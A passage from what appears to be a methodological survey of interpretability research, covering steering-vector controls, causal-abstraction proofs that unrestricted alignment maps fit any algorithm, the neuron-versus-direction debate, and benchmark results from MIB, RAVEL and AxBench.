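Defenders of steering can reply that researchers seldom rely on steering in one direction at one strength. If stronger steering has a larger effect and steering the opposite way has the opposite effect, disturbance alone is an unlikely explanation. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model's stories towards and away from events of a type labelled SOCIAL at six strengths. At strength 16, steering towards these events made their share 24 percentage points higher than steering in a random direction did, and steering away made it 18 points lower. At strength 32, the differences were 34 and 25 points. Compared with no steering, steering towards and steering away both had a clear effect only at these two strengths, although steering away already had one at strength 8.

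The random direction had an effect too, lowering the share by 7 points at strength 16 and by 8 points at strength 32. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found something similar when steering models between Chinese and English. The learned direction worked better than random pushes of the same length, but some of the larger models also drifted noticeably towards English after random pushes. Comparing the learned direction only with no steering would have overstated its own effect, because almost any push might have produced part of the change.

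Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, compared steering vectors with three kinds of control on four models and seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The first control was a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. The second was made by the same procedure as the steering vector, but with shuffled labels. The third disturbed unrelated outputs as much as the steering vector did. The steering vectors had a substantially larger effect than any of the controls.

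These controls rule out the size of the intervention, the averaging procedure and general disruption as the main explanation. They don't rule out a rival description such as "business email", because a vector for business emails would also outperform all three controls. They also don't show that v is unique. Dose-response curves don't show this either, since v + n has the same curve as v if n is in the null space.

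Transfer to new settings is a stronger test of meaning, if the settings really differ. Raj chose the layer and strength of each push on one set of questions, then tested them unchanged on another. The effects on the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.945, but they transferred less evenly to text that the models wrote freely. Raj also set limits on side effects. When scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning could fall by at most one percentage point, only 37.5 per cent of the chosen pushes met both the behavioural and the capability requirements on new data. With a limit of three points, 72.7 per cent did.

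Researchers can use a new set of similar questions to test whether the effect was an accident of the first set. To test whether the vector's label is correct, they need questions that separate the intended concept from its rivals, as Yu and colleagues' questions did. If the vector is labelled "formality", for example, a researcher could apply it to text messages and to business emails, and check whether it makes the messages more formal or merely turns them into emails.

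The most persuasive evidence that steering does not just return the researcher's assumptions comes from effects that nobody would have predicted from a vector's label. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) steered reasoning models with vectors for 53 mathematical concepts. At moderate strength, 48 of the vectors moved one model's text towards their own concept, as measured by having the unsteered model reread the text. At high strength, 94 per cent of the words were connectives such as "So", "Therefore" and "Let". Neither random directions nor a general vector for mathematics had this effect.

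If a concept vector just made the model write about its concept, a stronger push should have produced more of the concept rather than connectives. The connectives therefore count against this interpretation, though the result does not suggest a better one. Ordinary breakdown from too strong a push is also unlikely to explain them, since random pushes did not break the text in this way. No probe score would have revealed the problem, and a score for the intended concept would only have fallen, so the researchers had to read the output to notice the connectives.

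Looking at a model's most probable next words can partly replace a judge. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) tracked next-word probabilities as steering strength increased. For vectors built to express joy, depression and evil, many of the eight most probable words at extreme strengths were related to the concept. The researchers still had to decide which words counted as related, but they could see every candidate, including those that did not fit.

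### Eight analysts with steering tools

If steering needs no theory of what a component means, people should be able to use it without one. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) gave steering tools to eight machine-learning researchers and engineers, seven of whom had never used steering. Their two tasks were to correct mistakes by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one, words written on a picture misled the model, and in the other, the model assigned women to lower-status jobs than men.

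The tool used a sparse autoencoder to break each activation into components. It ranked the components by their contribution to the model's answer and showed a description and example images for each. At first the participants could only inspect the components. Later they could also rescale one, from zero to twice its normal value, and see how the answer changed. Rescaling differs from adding a vector because it changes the strength of a component that the image already activates.

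All eight participants corrected both kinds of mistake. Six stated a hypothesis before they intervened, and two explored without one. One of those two corrected the mistake about written words on the fourth attempt without recognising either the problem or the component responsible. An intervention can therefore succeed, and be useful, even when the person making it has no theory of what is wrong, so success is poor evidence of understanding.

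Before the explorers began, however, the autoencoder had divided the activation into components, and the tool had named and ranked them. Seven participants looked through the descriptions and images for suspicious components. Seven mostly tried switching components off, and only two tried strengthening the ones they wanted. Labarta and colleagues suspect that the ranking encouraged participants to switch components off, because it put those that contributed most to the wrong answer at the top. Five participants volunteered doubts about what their tests had shown. One raised the problem of side effects by asking whether the components were independent or influenced one another.

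The study was small, and everyone used steering only after inspection, so practice may account for some of the change in how they reasoned. Both mistakes also had causes that were visible in the picture. One participant asked for a case that people could not work out on their own. Participants could not have inferred a component's meaning from the picture in such a case, so it would have been a harder test of whether steering can reveal a meaning nobody had guessed.

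## Proofs about what interventions can identify

Experiments can show that one label fits a steering vector better than another, but some questions would stay open no matter how many experiments researchers ran, and a proof can identify them. The relevant proofs are about causal abstraction, a precise account of what it means for an algorithm to describe a network.

### When an algorithm describes a network

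An algorithm, for this purpose, is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from those before it. An alignment map translates a network's activations into values of these variables. Suppose a researcher changes something inside the network, lets the network finish and translates the result. Suppose the researcher also translates the change itself and makes it in the algorithm. According to a definition that goes back to Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern (2019), the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if both procedures always give the same values:

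translation of (network after the change) = algorithm after the translated change.

Interchange intervention accuracy, the score used in DAS, only partly tests this, because it compares final answers and uses only patches from other runs.

Consider a network that receives three digits, p, q and r, each 0 or 1, and determines whether all three are 1. Its hidden units hold p, q and r, and it outputs yes if their sum is more than 2.5. One algorithm for this task computes whether p and q are both 1, then combines the result with r. To test whether the network fits this algorithm, we patch units 1 and 2 together. If we copy them from the run on (1, 1, 0) into the run on (0, 0, 1), the activation becomes (1, 1, 1) and the network outputs yes. This matches the algorithm, because p and q are both 1 in the first run and r is 1 in the second. The network matches the algorithm on all 64 ordered pairs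 of inputs.

A rival algorithm computes whether q and r are both 1, then combines the result with p. We test it by patching units 2 and 3, and it also agrees with the network on all 64 pairs. But the network adds up the three units in a single step, so it computes neither algorithm's intermediate result. We did not train or rotate anything to get these scores, and every patched activation also occurs on ordinary inputs. Perfect accuracy can therefore fail to single out an algorithm even under these strict conditions.

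*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Méloux and colleagues, reports the same problem in networks trained on simple logical functions and kept small enough to list and check every candidate explanation. Several algorithms were causally aligned with the same network, and a single algorithm could be aligned with different subspaces of it. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and some circuits had more than one interpretation.

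Both algorithms for the three digits correctly summarize how the network responds to patches, much as (2 × 3) × 4 and 2 × (3 × 4) both equal 24, so they need not contradict each other. The patches do not support the further claim that the network checks p and q *first*.

### A proof that any algorithm will fit

How many algorithms fit depends on which alignment maps a researcher allows. DAS allows only rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map may be any function at all, as long as it is invertible and treats each layer separately. They proved that such a map can then align any network perfectly with any algorithm, given five assumptions:

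1. One could list the possible inputs one after another. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. At every layer, and for each possible answer, some activation would make the later layers give that answer.
4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with some room to spare in each layer.
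5. The network already performs the task correctly.

The fifth assumption limits "any algorithm" to algorithms for a task the network can do, and the theorem matches the network with all of these. The theorem also covers only patches whose values come from other runs, but those are the patches researchers use in practice.

The other assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly satisfy the second assumption when their weights are random, if one ignores rounding. Some networks do lose information. A language model may also be unable to produce certain words whatever its activations, which would violate the third assumption, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

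The three-unit network from earlier sections shows how such a map works. It computes h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Someone might claim that the network copies whole numbers by splitting off the last digit and then adding it back, so that 47 becomes 40 and 7 and then 47 again. If that were true, patching the last digit from a run on 25 into a run on 47 should give 45.

Write A(s, b) for the answer that the algorithm gives when the last digit comes from s and the rest of the number from b, so that A(25, 47) = 45. Now describe each activation with three new coordinates:

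c₁ = h₁, c₂ = h₂ − (A(h₁, h₃) − h₃)/2, c₃ = h₃.

On an ordinary run h₁ and h₃ are both x, and A(x, x) = x, so the new coordinates are (x, 0, x), exactly the same as the old ones. Let c₁ stand for the variable "last digit". Patching it from the run on 25 into the run on 47 gives (25, 0, 47). To translate this back into an activation, we solve the middle equation for h₂:

h₂ = 0 + (45 − 47)/2 = −1.

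The patched activation is (25, −1, 47), and the network outputs 2·(−1) + 47 = 45, as predicted. The same formula gives the predicted answer for every pair of whole numbers, so interchange intervention accuracy is 100 per cent. But the network never separates a number into digits. The formula for c₂ contains the digit algorithm, and the map uses unit 2, which is always 0 on ordinary inputs, to make the network's output match the algorithm's. We could replace A with any other roundabout way of copying a number and get 100 per cent again.

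Sutter and colleagues' general proof uses the same trick. They choose new coordinates so that each one takes a different value for every activation that can occur. In the small network, units 1 and 3 already have this property. The value of one such coordinate is enough to work out the whole input, and therefore the value of any variable in any algorithm.

A patch replaces one serial number with another run's, leaving a mismatched combination that never occurs on an ordinary run. The map may therefore assign this combination to any unused activation. The mismatched numbers determine both inputs, and hence the answer the algorithm would give, so the map assigns the combination to an unused activation from which the later layers produce that answer. There are always enough such activations, because activation space has uncountably many points and only countably many are needed. Repeating this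 for each layer completes the proof.

### Random networks with perfect scores

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited amount of data. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps, comparing rotations, reversible neural networks, and maps that assign single units to variables. A reversible network is built from steps like the formula for c₂, which adds a function of some coordinates to another coordinate and can always be undone.

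They began with the four-object task from the patching section, in which a network judges whether two pairs of objects are either both matched or both unmatched. When they used rotations as maps on a small trained network, accuracy for the algorithm that compares both pairs fell in the third layer. With reversible networks as maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers. The difference between layers, which a researcher might take as evidence that the two comparisons are present in the earlier layers and gone by the third, therefore depended on the kind of map. The most flexible map still reached more than 80 per cent on networks with random weights, which cannot do the task.

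They next tested the name task on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. Before any training, accuracy was 100 per cent for models of every size. The two smallest models never learned the task, and their accuracy was somewhat lower after training than with random weights.

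This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network performs the task. Without patching, the map and its inverse cancel out, so a model that gets the names wrong will still get them wrong. But in a patched run, the map can produce any activation, including one that leads to the right name.

Sutter and colleagues also followed the 410-million-parameter model through training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

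| Alignment map | Accuracy over the course of training |
|---|---|
| Reversible network with 8 layers | nearly perfect throughout, even with random weights |
| Reversible network with 4 layers | nearly perfect for most of training, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Reversible network with 1 or 2 layers | perfect only later in training |
| Rotation | close to perfect only at the end, roughly following the model's own performance |

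As training proceeds, simpler and simpler maps work. The simplest map that works therefore gives some evidence of whether the model has learned the task, but the eight-layer map's score does not.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It compares these cases to a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. For an alignment map, one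 alternative is that the same kind of map would do equally well on an untrained network. This was true in the name task, so the perfect score there was no evidence for the algorithm.

### Powerful decoders and powerful maps

Researchers had already met this problem with flexible probes, which can decode anything the input determines if the second of the five assumptions holds. The theorem also relies on the third assumption, that every possible answer has some activation that produces it. A powerful map can therefore decode whatever it needs from the two runs, as a powerful probe could, and then choose an activation that produces the desired output.

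The remedies are similar too. Besides using Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, researchers plotted accuracy against the probe's complexity, or counted how many bits it takes to communicate the labels using the probe. Sutter and colleagues think this debate was never settled. Nobody could say how complex a probe should be without some theory of how networks encode information, and the same now holds for alignment maps.

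DAS already weakened the claim that researchers don't arrange the result of an intervention, but a search limited to rotations can still fail. With unrestricted maps, a perfect score is guaranteed before the experiment begins, so by the test for circularity it is no evidence that the model implements the algorithm.

The theorem affects the claim that some *part* of the activation is a particular variable, because that claim relies on the map to define the part. It does not affect whole-state patching, which needs no map.

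### Three grades of question

Joshi and colleagues offer a way to avoid overstating such claims. They use Judea Pearl's division of causal questions into three levels, each of which needs stronger evidence than the one before, and illustrate it with a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Grade | Question | What a positive answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at this layer predict refusal? | Refusal can be decoded here |
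| Intervention | Does setting these activations to a chosen value change how often the model refuses? | Changing them changes refusal under the conditions tested |
| Counterfactual | The model complied with this harmful request. What change to its activations would have made it refuse? | That change would have worked in this run |

Joshi and colleagues read 50 interpretability papers and compared 186 claims with the evidence behind them. About half could be read as claims of a higher grade than the evidence supported. They call this a potential gap because the grade of a claim depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes".

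Counterfactual questions are the hardest in medicine because nobody can go back and withhold a drug from a patient who took it. With a network, a researcher can run the same prompt again with altered activations, which answers the counterfactual question in the table. But people usually care about a different kind of question, such as whether the model would have refused if it had regarded the request as dangerous. To ask that, a researcher has to specify which activations amount to regarding a request as dangerous, which requires an alignment map. Joshi and colleagues list the conditions under which patching answers a counterfactual question as an open problem.

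Even evidence of the right grade may not give a unique answer. Joshi and colleagues call hypotheses equivalent if no available interaction with the model can distinguish them. A quantity is identifiable up to an equivalence class if the evidence determines the correct class but not which member is correct. The two algorithms for the three digits are equivalent when the evidence consists of patches scored by the final answer. Two steering vectors that differ only in the null space are also equivalent to each other. In these terms, Sutter and colleagues proved that with unrestricted maps, every algorithm for the task is in the same class.

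How small the class needs to be depends on what the result is for. Joshi and colleagues suggest that someone who wants to sort activations into two kinds can tolerate any linear change of coordinates, since it leaves the two kinds separable. Someone who wants to steer a model may need to know only the subspace that holds a concept. Someone who wants to edit one piece of knowledge without disturbing others has to identify each variable separately. A lack of uniqueness is harmless when every member of the class would justify the same action, but it is a serious problem when a researcher presents one member as *the* mechanism.

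### Is a trivial map still an explanation?

Philosophers had a version of this debate long before researchers patched language models. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if implementing a program only requires some mapping from physical states to the program's states, then almost any object implements almost any program. David Chalmers answered that an object must also have separate parts that correspond to the program's components and affect one another in the same way. Many thought such causal conditions solved the problem. In their 2025 account of computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues recognise that the theorem revives the problem in a stronger form, because the unrestricted maps satisfy the causal conditions too.

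They are nevertheless inclined to accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map aligns with it, because the map provides real control. Anybody who has the formula for c₂ can replace the "last digit" of the three-unit network's output at will. In their view, however, the formula lacks explanatory value.

They illustrate the difference with a circuit for the four-object task. The circuit compares the first pair of objects and separately computes the final answer directly from all four, without ever comparing the second pair by itself. But the second pair match exactly when the first comparison and the final answer agree, so one can define "the second pair match" from those two values. Under this description, the circuit implements the algorithm that compares both pairs. Many people would object that the circuit doesn't really work that way, and Geiger and colleagues think this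 objection is about what makes an explanation good.

For them, a good explanation predicts behaviour in cases that nobody has yet observed. If a child solves the four-object puzzle with shapes and faces by checking whether the two objects in each pair are the same, the child should also solve it when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the explanation was wrong or too broad. They add that the maps in the theorem are contrived and very hard to find, and that even reversible networks with many layers could not learn them. In the four-object experiments, that is true only of the algorithm that copies the first object, which stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Reversible networks learned the maps almost perfectly for the other algorithms and for the name task.

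Testing maps on new inputs shows that some of them fail to generalize. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. In their main experiments, the maps had passed tests on new sentences with familiar names. The result of such a test therefore depends heavily on how much the new inputs differ from the training inputs.

Even a demanding test of generalisation, which rules out maps that have memorised their training data, doesn't rule out maps that have learned to carry out the algorithm themselves. The formula for c₂, for example, works for every whole number because it contains the whole digit algorithm rather than a table of examples. Researchers therefore still need to limit how much a map can compute.

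A better test is whether the algorithm predicts what the unpatched network does. Geiger and colleagues cite 2025 work by Huang and colleagues, who located variables with linear maps and used them to predict how models would behave on variants of a task. For a model that judges whether a price lies between two amounts, a variant might state the price in Turkish lira. The answers come from ordinary runs, so a map cannot produce a success by pushing the network to a convenient activation.

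### Can linearity fail a test?

The most common limit on alignment maps is to allow only linear ones, and it does exclude the digit algorithm. In the three-unit network, patching along any direction from a run on s into a run on b gives the output

b + e(s − b),

where e depends only on the direction. Replacing the last digit of 47 with that of 25 requires e = 1/11, because 47 − 22/11 = 45. Replacing the last digit of 46 with that of 25 requires e = 1/21. No direction does both, so with rotations the false hypothesis fails, as it should.

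A linear limit can also exclude true hypotheses. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as an order of magnitude. If a symbol occurs twice, its two positions share one line, much as the tens and units of 47 share one number. To change one occurrence and leave the other alone, a researcher needs a non-linear map that can separate orders of magnitude. Such a map is correct for these networks, though it is absurd for the three-unit network. A linear limit may therefore hide what a network does, but without any limit every hypothesis succeeds, a problem that Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma.

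Restricting maps to linear ones therefore assumes a theory, that networks encode variables linearly, and the recurrent networks show that it can be false. The theory is harder to test in large language models. If a search with rotations fails, the variable may be encoded non-linearly or may be absent. A search with a flexible non-linear map can't distinguish these cases, because it would succeed in both.

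The scores of rotations tracked the Pythia model's performance during training, while those of the eight-layer map did not. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis for the name task, but they admit that they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even rotations can partly learn the task. The comparison is good evidence that a rotation's score depends on what the model has learned, but it doesn't show that the model encodes everything linearly.

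Some variables in language models need more than one dimension, such as the days of the week, which researchers found arranged in a circle. Geiger and colleagues knew of no non-linear example in a pretrained large language model, but this is weaker evidence against such examples because most searches assumed linearity from the start.

### Neurons or directions

In late 2026 a dispute began over a stricter limit, which allows no rotation and treats individual neurons as the network's variables. Most researchers had given up on neurons because many of them seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents those concepts as overlapping directions. If so, researchers would need a tool such as a sparse autoencoder to recover the directions.

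In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to produce some of that evidence, including the finding that a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that this neuron detects a V shape common to both. Cammarata estimates that, when positive and negative activations are counted separately, about 90 per cent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. A 2023 project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable.

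The difference comes partly from better tools and newer models, and partly from decisions about what to count. One neuron responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines. Software that judged the neuron only by the preceding text also found seemingly unrelated functions, but many of these turned out to be cases where the next word was "boat". Cammarata says the percentage depends on how weak an activation one includes and what one counts as a single thing, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

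Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, relied more on interventions. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it, and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of a Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases the researchers sampled.

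In the same news summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University, one of the developers of DAS, describes Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by Cammarata's colleagues, reported that a model's predictions are almost as good when it keeps only its most active neurons for each word. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated this kind of test on 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as the models grew, which makes the larger models look cleaner, but the number it needs rose about twentyfold, which makes them look more complicated.

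One argument for preferring neurons to other axes doesn't depend on whether people can describe them. Rotating the axes leaves a network's computation unchanged only while the network is taking weighted sums. Inside an MLP layer, each neuron also applies a non-linear function. If that function replaces negative numbers with zero, it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). Because rotating first changes the result, the neurons' axes have a special role in these layers. The residual stream has no such function acting on each unit, so the argument gives no reason to prefer its individual units. The argument also doesn't guarantee that anyone can make sense of a neuron's role.

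The evidence for neurons and the evidence for directions mostly answer different questions. Cammarata asks whether each neuron has a role that people can describe, as do Shone and Dunlap, while DAS is used to find where in the network a particular variable is. In the four-object experiments, maps limited to single units generally did worst, and rotations did much better. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually meant changing many neurons, although most of these represented concepts related to the fact. A neuron can have a single clear role even if the variable a researcher is looking for is spread over many neurons, in which case patching one neuron will miss the variable.

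## Tests on networks with known variables, and agreement between methods

Scientists trust an instrument partly because it gives the right answer on cases they already understand, as Franklin's spectrometer did with hydrogen, and partly because unrelated instruments agree with it, as Hacking's two microscopes did. Interpretability researchers have tried both checks. Calibrating a method requires a right answer fixed in advance, which they have obtained by building networks around a chosen algorithm, testing ordinary models on facts about the world, and generating sentences whose properties they control.

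### Networks built around an algorithm

*Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a short, human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, so the programmer knows which component computes which variable. Compiled transformers are much sparser than trained ones, so Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained more realistic networks to contain known circuits. Their procedure assigns variables to components, patches those components during training, and adjusts the weights until the outputs match the algorithm's. It also trains the remaining components to have no effect on the output. DAS, by contrast, keeps the network fixed and searches for patches that agree with an algorithm.

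Researchers can use networks trained to contain a known circuit to test whether a method finds that circuit without being given its location. These tests can't show that patching works in general, because the networks were trained so that patching the right component has the predicted effect.

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), applied this test to a network trained to perform the name task through a known circuit. The researchers used each method to score the importance of every connection between components, then calculated the probability that a connection inside the circuit scored higher than one outside it. Nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2, so for that model they measured how much each method's circuits differed in behaviour from the whole model, averaged over circuits of different sizes.

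| Method | Built network (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) | GPT-2 (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Estimating the effects of patches from gradients (two versions) | 0.81 and 0.71 | 0.03 and 0.03 |
| Comparing what one component writes with what the next receives, without intervening | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Patching each connection was the best method on GPT-2, but it did worse than random scores on the one network whose circuit Mueller and colleagues knew. They offer two explanations. Patching was so slow that they used fewer examples, and testing one connection at a time can miss effects that several connections produce together. The second explanation can't account for why patching and the gradient methods differed, because the gradient methods also treat each connection separately.

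The method that doesn't intervene matched one of the gradient methods on the built network but fell far behind on GPT-2. The GPT-2 measure replaces everything outside the proposed circuit with activations from another input, which favors methods that search with the same replacement. In the comparison against a list of true connections, interventions had no consistent advantage over observation. But this result comes from only one small network, and the random scores averaged 0.44 instead of 0.5, so small differences mean little.

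### Testing methods on known facts

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether methods can separate one attribute from the others, using facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. These facts, such as Paris being in Europe and Tokyo in Asia, are true regardless of what a language model does internally.

Suppose a method has proposed a subspace for a city's continent. Patching it from a sentence about Tokyo into "Paris is in the continent of" should change the answer from Europe to Asia. Patching it into "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as French. The Cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute whose answers change as they should, and the Isolate score is the share of prompts about other attributes whose answers stay the same. The overall score averages the two. The team tested a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model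 on new entities and, separately, on new prompts.

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Subspace found by a linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Single units selected by patching | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| DAS trained also to leave other attributes alone | 60.1% | 65.6% |

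A patch that changed nothing would fail nearly every Cause test and pass every Isolate test, so it would score about 50 per cent. The autoencoder and the probe scored close to this, and only the two versions of DAS scored clearly higher. Even ordinary DAS isolated attributes poorly. Patching its subspace for a city's continent also changed the city's time zone 62 per cent of the time.

DAS also had an advantage, because its training rewards what the Cause score measures, and the version in the last row trains on both halves of the overall score. The ranking therefore shows that training on interventions is a good way to find subspaces that pass intervention tests, but it doesn't show that the model uses those subspaces.

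Mueller and colleagues repeated the test on newer models and found a similar order. When they used DAS to intervene on the continent variable in Llama 3.1, the model gave the predicted answer 75 per cent of the time on average across layers. The figure was 68 per cent for single units selected by patching, 64 per cent for autoencoder features and 53 per cent for whole activations. Across their tasks, autoencoder features generally did no better than single units.

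Another of their variables, the carried digit in addition, shows why ordinary models are awkward for calibration. Someone who adds 17 and 25 on paper carries a one from the units to the tens. If a model does the same, then patching in the carried digit from 30 + 47, which is zero, should change the answer from 42 to 32. DAS produced the predicted answers in 31 per cent of cases in Gemma 2, which was no better than chance, and in 54 per cent in Llama 3.1. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may encode it non-linearly. Because the researchers don't know whether a model computes the carried digit, a low score could mean either that the method failed or that the model doesn't compute it.

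High scores can be ambiguous too. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe a competition on the same benchmark. One team added a simple non-linear function to DAS and raised the score for the continent in Llama 3.1 from 75 to 84 per cent. Arad and colleagues warn that such methods may learn a variable themselves instead of finding it in the model, as Sutter and colleagues' theorem suggests. For the carried digit, the simple version scored 53 per cent and DAS scored 54, so the added function evidently could not learn just any variable. The team did not try its more flexible version on that task.

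### Four concepts and their side effects

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, wrote a program that generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain. They could also control how strongly two properties were correlated, such as positive sentiment and a scientific subject, by repeating selected sentences in the training set. They ran the sentences through two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, and trained probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations.

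Probes identified the concepts best until the correlation between the two chosen properties reached about 0.9. It generally took about ten autoencoder features to capture each concept fully, but most features responded to a single concept, so the researchers expected that steering one feature would not affect unrelated concepts.

For each value of a concept, such as "past tense", they selected the autoencoder feature that correlated with it most strongly and set that feature to five times its highest activation in the training data. They then used probes on the model's last layer to measure how much the log-odds of every value changed. Steering raised the log-odds of the intended value, but it also changed those of many unrelated values.

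They define selectivity as the size of the effect on the target divided by the sum of the effects on all values of the other concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across models and autoencoders. The measure is strict because the sum covers seven to nine other values. At a selectivity of 0.25, a typical unrelated value moved about half as far as the target, and at 0.84 it moved about a seventh as far.

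Steering two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. The spillover therefore came from each feature's own side effects, not from interference between features. Mueller, Lee and colleagues conclude that showing that two mechanisms' subspaces don't interact doesn't establish that the mechanisms are independent.

This is good evidence that an intervention can overturn an expectation based on decoding, but the study also used decoding to measure the intervention's effects. As in the Bloom's taxonomy study, a push can shift a probe's score just by persisting to the last layer. Two pushes add up automatically, and any overlap with another probe's weights appears as spillover, whether or not the model's text would change. The pushes were also far outside the normal range. Testing the same features at ordinary strengths and scoring the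 text the model writes would show how much of the spillover affects behaviour.

### Where decoding gives the better direction

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares how well directions detect a concept with how well they steer towards it. It uses 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and two Gemma 2 models. The supervised methods have 144 labelled examples for each concept. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it. For steering, a language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

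| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between two averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained to detect and steer together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Autoencoder feature labelled with the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature that detects the concept best | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

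The top three methods were statistically indistinguishable at detecting concepts, but their steering scores ranged from 0.098 to 0.543. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detected a concept greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. How well a direction decodes a concept is therefore a poor guide to the effect of steering along it.

Training through interventions did not guarantee good steering either. The difference between averages, which can be calculated without intervening, scored about nine times as high as the vector trained only to steer. Part of that gap may come from scaling, because the researchers fixed the length of the other vectors during training but left the steering-only vector's length free and rescaled it for the test. The best direction came from training on both tasks at once.

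AxBench provides less evidence about what the models represent. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 at detection, so the detection scores could hardly show that activations hold anything beyond the wording. Prompting steered the models best, though it doesn't identify any direction in their activations.

The ranking also depends on how researchers choose and label features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled autoencoder features with a supervised procedure, and the features then steered nearly as well as AxBench's reference version of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that had scored 0.615. Much of the autoencoders' poor result therefore came from the earlier selection and labelling rather than from the directions themselves.

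Decoding can also do better when the aim is to reproduce what the network does, not to produce the largest effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that, under simplifying conditions, patching along the difference between averages has approximately the same effect as patching the whole state, whereas patching along a direction trained for a large effect overshoots. In the three-unit network, the difference between the average activations for large and small x lies along (1, 0, 1)/√2, and patching along this direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state. A benchmark that ranks methods by effect size would place this direction below the one that doubles the effect.

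### Steering, erasure and DAS on one direction

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied three interventions to directions that distinguish correct from incorrect answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In eleven models, probes ranked a random correct answer above a random incorrect one 80% to 97% of the time.

First they steered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model along the probe's direction. Without steering, the model got 56 per cent of held-out questions wrong. The error rate rose to 61 per cent with the strongest push towards "incorrect" and fell to 52 per cent with the strongest push towards "correct". Pushes in random or perpendicular directions changed it by less than one percentage point. Five other models gave similar results.

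To test erasure, the researchers removed the correctness direction from the activations and checked whether a probe could still distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. In all five models they tried, the probe's score fell to chance level, between 0.48 and 0.51.

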